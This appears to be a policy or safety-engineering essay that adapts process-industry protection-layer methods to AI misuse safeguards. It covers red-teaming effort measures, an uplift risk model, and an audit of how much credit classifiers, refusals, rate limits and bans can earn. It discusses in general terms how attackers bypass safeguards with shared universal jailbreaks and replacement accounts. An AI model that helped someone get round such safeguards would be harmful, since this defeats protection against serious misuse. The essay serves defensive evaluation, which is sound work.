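In the first step, specialists write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers from the guarded model, in whatever order they like. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's. The developer then has a curve for each red-teamer that relates the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled.

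Bans would keep interrupting this exercise, so the developer measures their effect separately. It lets the main team keep its accounts but tells the team when it would have lost one, and increases the team's total by the time needed to replace it. A second team measures the replacement time by trying to get new accounts past the identity check. If a red-teamer spends 10 hours on a jailbreak and would have lost three accounts that each take 8 hours to replace, the total is 34 hours.

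The second step turns effort into risk through what the paper calls an uplift model. Experts estimate how many attempts occur each year, how much damage a success does, how long people are prepared to keep trying, and how the chance of success grows with time. They do this for a world without the model and for one with the unguarded model. The safeguards then stretch the unguarded model's curve:

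p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a person makes per day, and E(r) is the extra days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. A person who needs 120 requests and makes two a day finishes in 60 days with the unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds 90 days, the same chance of success takes 150 days.

The following figures are invented to show how the model works. They assume 50 attempts a year and a 10% chance of success for anyone who stays to the end.

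| | Days needed | People who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 180 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Unguarded model | 60 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Guarded model | 150 | 2% | 0.10 |

The unguarded model adds 0.95 successes a year and the guarded one 0.05, so the safeguards remove about 95% of the added risk without making any part of the task impossible. This result depends heavily on the estimate of how many people persist. If 5% of people, rather than 2%, would carry on for 150 days, the guarded model adds 0.20 successes a year, four times as many, even though the red team's findings are the same.

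The third step continues after release. Red-teamers keep looking for weaknesses, and they search social media and black markets as attackers would. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, the paper simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In the example run, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attempts take a long time and attackers whom the safeguards had delayed still have most of their work left.

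### Assumptions in the safety case

The paper lists six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledges that some are false, though it argues that a developer can make all of them conservative:

- Nobody succeeds in less than the two weeks that define an attempt.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The model affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
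- Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded model.
- Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more.

The second and third assumptions are the most doubtful when users share methods. A widely publicised jailbreak could persuade people who would not otherwise have bothered to try, and the simulation explicitly assumes this doesn't happen. A developer could allow for it by assuming more attempts, but would have to guess how many.

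The month for repairs starts when the developer identifies the problem, so if the risk would cross the limit in three months, the developer has two months to notice the problem. The biological classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for 11 months. The paper claims that the safeguards stay in place, but supports this with the developer's own commitments and the argument that an outsider is unlikely to remove them. Proof tests on every route would be better evidence.

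Daily retraining creates another difficulty. It closes known weaknesses quickly, and the formula for harmful answers shows how valuable that is. But each new version needs its own tests, as the IET points out, so a developer who retrains every 24 hours would have to automate those tests.

The method suits harms that take weeks and many requests. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. If three answers are enough and the harm follows within days, a one-month response comes too late. Many of the safety case's claims also rest on expert judgement, including those about the number of attempts and people's willingness to persist.

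### Probability or effort

The best reason to keep a failure probability is that an assessor can compare a classifier's 0.05 with an operator's 0.1 and a company's limit on accident frequency. The assessor can't multiply "30 hours of expert work" by a relief valve's 0.01. Unlike a claim that a classifier is "extremely difficult to break", a probability also requires the provider to define what counts as a demand and a failure, and then run enough tests to support the figure.

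Effort is closer to what attackers experience. It includes retries, learning and replacement accounts, which a miss rate per request leaves out, and it lets a developer add the time attackers lose to bans to the time they spend on jailbreaks. It also reflects the easiest bypass, because an attacker who looks for that bypass will use it every time, even if ordinary requests rarely take that route, and the only effort required is finding it.

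Effort is a less reliable measure when attackers share jailbreaks. The first person to find a jailbreak may need 30 hours, but the next can copy it in a few minutes. A red-team result therefore estimates the effort needed to discover a jailbreak, and a typical attacker may need far less. Clymer and colleagues address this by letting red-teamers buy and copy methods as attackers would, which works only if the red-teamers find the methods in circulation. Hours of human work also become a poor measure once software can search for jailbreaks automatically, and the cost in money may be more informative.

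The uplift model connects the two measures. It takes hours as its input and produces an expected number of successes, which an assessor can compare with a limit. The choice is mostly about which to measure directly. A probability per demand suits random breakdowns, such as a classifier service that stops without warning. It also suits people who ask for something forbidden in plain words and give up when refused. For people who keep trying, it is better to measure effort, and any probability derived from it should apply to a whole attempt. That probability also needs a date, because a method posted online the next day can make it obsolete.

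## How much credit automated enforcement can earn

Engineers at chemical plants have long had to decide how much credit to give a plant's ordinary control system as a safeguard. The system is automatic and usually works, but its designers did not follow the safety standard. Most software that enforces a usage policy is in the same position.

IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, credits a protective function in such a system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. The plant must still document the function and test it often enough to justify that credit.

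### The cap and the limit of two

Kenexis illustrates the rules with a fired heater, in which liquid runs through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow drops, a tube can overheat and burst. The control system can turn the flame down to a minimum and sound an alarm so that an operator acts. If a pump failure caused the low flow, and the pump has its own switch outside the control system, the analyst may credit both responses. If a fault in the control system caused the low flow, the analyst may credit only one of them, because the control system may fill at most two roles in any one scenario, whether as cause or as protection.

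The limit of two agrees with more detailed calculations. Ed Marszal, who heads Kenexis and helps write the standard, found that two functions can share a central processor and still reach a combined factor of 100 if everything else is separate, including the sensors, circuit cards and valves. They cannot reach 1,000, because a processor failure can disable both.

A backup controller does not count as a second layer either, because it takes over only after the system detects that the first one has failed. A spare classifier that starts when the main one returns an error has the same weakness. It stays idle if the main classifier keeps running and scores everything as harmless.

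The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) applies the factor of ten to any instrumented protection that does not meet the standard. British industry and regulators wrote this guidance after petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in 2005 and the vapour exploded. The guidance gives a written procedure credit only as part of the layer it governs, because a procedure cannot identify a hazard or perform an action by itself. By the same reasoning, a usage policy would earn credit only as part of the specification for a classifier.

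### Whether the reasons carry over to AI

Ordinary automation calls for caution partly because changes to it are weakly controlled. Engineers may make small modifications to a control system without the re-evaluation that a safety system would need. The British guidance gives this example when explaining a related limit, under which plant operators may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than about once in 11 years. Even with a better record, operators can assume a lower rate only if they design and operate the whole system to the standard.

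This reason applies at least as strongly to AI providers. They retrain classifiers, change thresholds and replace models far more often than a refinery rewires its controls. One software flag turned off Anthropic's biological classifiers on its contractor platforms for 11 months.

The guidance also notes that protection outside the standard seldom comes with a reliability assessment. Most AI enforcement also lacks one, though Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than staff at a typical plant would know about a control loop.

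A control system may cause the accident it is meant to prevent. This concern also applies to the model's own refusals, but not to a separate classifier.

One reason to set the cap lower for AI is that its safeguards routinely face attackers. Kenexis notes that IEC 61511 has covered deliberate attacks since 2016, but in a plant they are only one cause of trouble among many. Software tests, however, take little effort to run, which is a reason to set the cap higher. Ten is therefore not necessarily the right cap for AI. The industrial rule mainly supports a general principle, that good performance does not earn a safeguard a large credit if nobody controls changes or checks for shared causes of failure.

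### A misuse scenario with assumed figures

Suppose a provider wants to know how often a serious misuse campaign will succeed, such as a weeks-long attempt to break into a power company's network. Every figure in the table is an illustrative assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Serious campaigns | 10 a year |
| Chance that the model's refusals fail to stop a campaign | 0.1 |
| Chance that the blocking classifier fails to stop it | 0.01 |
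| Chance that account termination fails to stop it | 0.1 |

Each probability covers a whole campaign, with all its retries and rewording. The provider multiplies them:

10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 successes a year

That is one success in a thousand years. If we also assume that the provider tolerates at most 0.01 successes a year, this rate is a tenth of the limit.

The three safeguards are together credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10,000, all of it through software. According to Kenexis, when industrial instruments alone must provide a factor of 10,000 or more, IEC 61511 requires engineers to look again for an inherently safer design or a safeguard that doesn't use instruments, and to recheck for common causes of failure. If they still rely on the instruments as a last resort, they must quantify how the layers depend on each other. An AI developer following this order would first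 ask whether it could remove some of the dangerous capability, as Moonshot tried to do by filtering its training data.

### Auditing the claim

An auditor starts with account termination and finds that the ban software acts only on the classifier's flags, so it cannot stop a campaign that the classifier misses. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns of the same problem with human checks. If finishing a task prompts a second person to check it, nobody checks a task that the first person forgot. The auditor removes the credit for termination, which raises the estimate to 0.01 successes a year.

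The auditor then compares the refusals with the classifier. The same company trained both from the same written policy, and nobody has measured how often both miss the same campaign, so the auditor counts them as one layer. Using the better of their two figures, 0.01, gives 0.1 successes a year.

Finally the auditor asks for the classifier's proof-test records. There are none, so nobody can show that it runs on every route to the model or that it still recognises current attacks. The classifier therefore earns no credit for its 0.01, just as the refinery's untested check valves earned none. The refusals still count, at 0.1, on the further assumption that the provider has test records for them.

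| Stage of the audit | Failure probability that remains | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's claim | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Termination depends on the classifier's flag | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Refusals and classifier share blind spots | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Classifier has no proof-test records | 0.1 | 1 |

The audited estimate is a thousand times the original and a hundred times the assumed limit, although the software is the same. If the refusals also lacked test records, the estimate would be 10 a year, the same as with no safeguards.

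One success a year is the lowest figure the provider can defend with the evidence it has, not a forecast. The classifier may well be stopping most campaigns, and the true figure could be far lower. The largest uncertainty comes from dependence and missing records, which account for a factor of a thousand. Even a fivefold error in the provider's guess at the number of campaigns would be small by comparison.

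The industrial caps give a similar answer without an audit. If each layer may claim at most a tenfold reduction and only two layers may count, the result is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year. If the assessor treats the model as the cause of the harm and allows only one layer, the result is 1 a year. Crude rules like these are useful when an outsider cannot inspect the system. *Demonstrating Separation and Independence of Automated Systems* (2015) points out that even in chemical plants, modern integrated control and safety systems can make independence hard for anyone but an automation specialist to demonstrate.

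Mistakes of this kind are common in real analyses. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies that British fuel storage sites had submitted to the regulator after Buncefield. Most of the studies used some data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain, and some handled dependencies between causes and protection layers inconsistently. Only one included a sensitivity study, which recalculates the result with different inputs, and it varied a single input. These sites were applying an established method to familiar equipment, so AI providers attempting the same calculation should expect to do worse at first.

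The audit also shows that the provider should test the classifier and the refusals together. Testing the classifier alone to a standard of 0.1 would not lower the estimate, because the refusals already provide that much and the two count as one layer. If the combined system let through 2% of realistic campaigns, the estimate would fall from 1 success a year to 0.2. Adding a ban that used payment records or connection data, and stopped nine in ten of the remaining campaigns before they finished, would lower it to 0.02. That is still twice the assumed limit, but the provider could measure the effect of each step.

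### What the public evidence shows for each mechanism

The table compares the four enforcement mechanisms on the points an auditor would check. "None published" means no provider appears to have released such evidence.

| | Blocking classifier | Rate limit | Identity check | Account termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Extensive red-teaming on a few dangerous subjects | Counts requests, does not detect misuse | Miss rate for forgeries and stand-ins: none published | Millions of bans reported, share of violators missed unknown |
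| Timeliness | Can stop an answer partway, but a key test also counted late flags as successes | Acts at the cap, too late for harm from one answer | Acts before access only where the provider requires it in advance | Often follows heavy use, time to ban: none published |
| Independence | Shares a policy, and sometimes internal signals, with the model | Unaffected by wording, but account pools defeat it and bans together | Unaffected by wording, but stand-ins defeat it and bans together | Often depends on the classifier's flags |
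| Proof testing | Anthropic describes regular test prompts on three platforms | Easy to test, results: none published | None published | None published, and OpenAI missed a banned user's second account |
| Bypass control | Exemptions partly disclosed, one accidental gap of 11 months | Customers may be able to buy more use | Covers a small share of users | Limited access to conversations on some cloud platforms |

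Blocking classifiers have by far the best evidence, and nearly all of it concerns detection. The missing evidence for rate limits would be easy to produce.

In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found similar weaknesses in AI controls generally. Monitoring mainly helps a company detect and escalate problems, so it reduces risk only if someone or something intervenes in time. Techniques that steer a model's behaviour while it runs are still brittle, and the review concludes that they do not yet provide meaningful safety assurances. Ziosi and colleagues also worry about durability, because users can undo some safeguards inside the model and a fragile safeguard can give a company false confidence.

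Anthropic's classifiers have done better in tests than that general picture suggests, but they have not been in service long. The current design is about a year old, and the company has retrained some of its classifiers in that time. A classifier's failure rate, unlike a relief valve's, is based on a few months with one version, while attacks were also changing.

### What codes and safety frameworks require

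The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the most detailed official guidance on the safety of frontier models. It is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to defining in advance how much risk is acceptable, deciding on that basis whether to proceed, and implementing appropriate safety measures. They also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether those measures work.

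The Code does not appear to assign a failure probability or a risk-reduction factor to any type of safeguard. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers may express a risk as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable form. Rating a risk "unlikely" and "high impact" is acceptable, so a developer can comply without estimating how often its classifier fails.

The Code's safety margin is closer to what a process engineer does. When developers compare a risk with their limit, they must leave room for uncertainty, including the chance that people will circumvent or deactivate the safeguards. The audit in the worked scenario found these problems. But a margin is hard to size without an estimate of how large the problems are, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out.

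Under the Code, providers also set the limit themselves, using measurable tiers, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator decides how often a catastrophic accident may happen. A company that chooses both the limit and the credit for its own safeguards can make almost any result acceptable, so evidence for the credit matters more.

Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' own frameworks generally rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in the model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, reaching a threshold triggers stronger safeguards. Unlike a protection layer analysis, a threshold shows when the company needs protection but not how much a given safeguard provides. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares developers' frameworks with the Code's requirement for risk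 limits, and lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

None of the five frameworks appears to give a safeguard numerical credit. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, a model was acceptable for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. That is a pass mark on a test, with no allowance for retries or for routes where the safeguards are off. Anthropic's estimate of how often a universal jailbreak might be publicly available went further, but it was an expectation about one threat, not a general rule for giving credit.

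*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests safety integrity levels as a possible template. Developers already sort AI models into levels by capability, which looks similar, but integrity levels are usually backed by an industry standard that sets out what a safety function must achieve. Feakins and colleagues think equivalent standards for particular AI hazards would be useful, though they acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

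### The objection that industrial methods do not transfer

In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recounts that this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Multiplying the four failure rates as if the mechanisms failed independently would have badly underestimated the danger.

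Ee and colleagues still recommend defence in depth (several layers of defence) for AI, but they take cybersecurity as their main model rather than nuclear power or chemical plants. Attackers are central to cybersecurity, and its practitioners are used to threats that keep changing. The paper adapts approaches such as organising a company's safety activities by function, assigning them to stages of development, and cataloguing the techniques that attackers use, none of which produces a failure probability.

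Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers should borrow much more from safety engineering, but they expect many of its quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier models. They also object to safety arguments that rest mainly on tests just before release. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the case for its safety.

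These objections are strong reasons not to multiply failure rates, but they matter much less for the questions an analyst asks first. Asking whether the initiating event could disable the safeguards would have exposed the problem with the bomb, and it also exposes the problem with a classifier whose users choose their words to defeat it. Cybersecurity frameworks have a different weakness. Ee and colleagues concede that the functional approach makes it hard to judge whether a set of measures covers the threats. An assessor could use a catalogue of attack techniques to decide what to test, then use the protection layer criteria to decide how much credit the results justify.

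### Zero, ten or more

Some assessors would give automated enforcement no numerical credit yet. Their best argument is that nobody knows enough to justify a number. Most misses are systematic, users adapt, and a shared jailbreak can raise a classifier's failure probability from very low to nearly 1 overnight. Ziosi and colleagues caution that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A company under pressure to release a model might also treat a tenfold credit as permission to release it.

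Giving zero credit has drawbacks too. It treats a classifier that withstood a thousand hours of attack the same as one nobody has tested, so testing doesn't improve a provider's assessment. The assessor also cannot say how much worse things get when a classifier is off. Zero credit is still right for identity checks and account bans for now, because nobody has published a miss rate for either.

A blocking classifier tested together with the model's refusals has the strongest case for a credit of a factor of ten. That is the smallest credit available, it matches what industry allows ordinary automation, and the best public evidence comes close to supporting it. Assuming a realistic campaign takes 40 hours, the 1,736 hours of red-teaming against Anthropic's final system amount to 43 campaigns with one success. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1 would take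 46 campaigns with one success, and 43 give about 94% confidence. The 94% figure is generous, because it ignores narrower successes and treats the campaigns as independent.

A factor of ten should therefore apply only to the subjects and kinds of attackers that the tests covered, and only on routes where ongoing tests show that the classifier works. It should lapse when the provider changes the classifier significantly or a working jailbreak becomes public, until new tests restore it. The audit could use the Process Safety Leadership Group's questions for any protection layer: how its performance can degrade, what to check, how often, and how to confirm that the checks happen.

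Others would allow a credit of more than ten wherever the evidence supports it. Industry already does this for relief valves, which earned a factor of 1,000 in the refinery example, and for instrumented systems built to the standard. A permanent cap would give providers little reason to improve a classifier once it reached ten. Tests of AI systems are also cheap enough that it may one day be possible to demonstrate a large credit.

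Classifiers still look far from earning more credit. Ruling out a failure probability of 0.01, with one successful attack allowed, takes 473 campaigns. At 40 hours each, that is about 19,000 hours of skilled attack, or 11 times what Anthropic's final system faced. Under the industrial model, lifting the cap on credit would also require a rigorous design process, and the planned ISO/IEC specification for AI has not yet been published.

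Conventional guards, such as denying an AI agent access to a company's payment system, are better candidates for a larger credit because engineers can inspect the permission settings and test them on every route. Such a guard could earn a factor of 100 or more against unauthorised payments, provided that few people can change the settings and somebody reviews each change.
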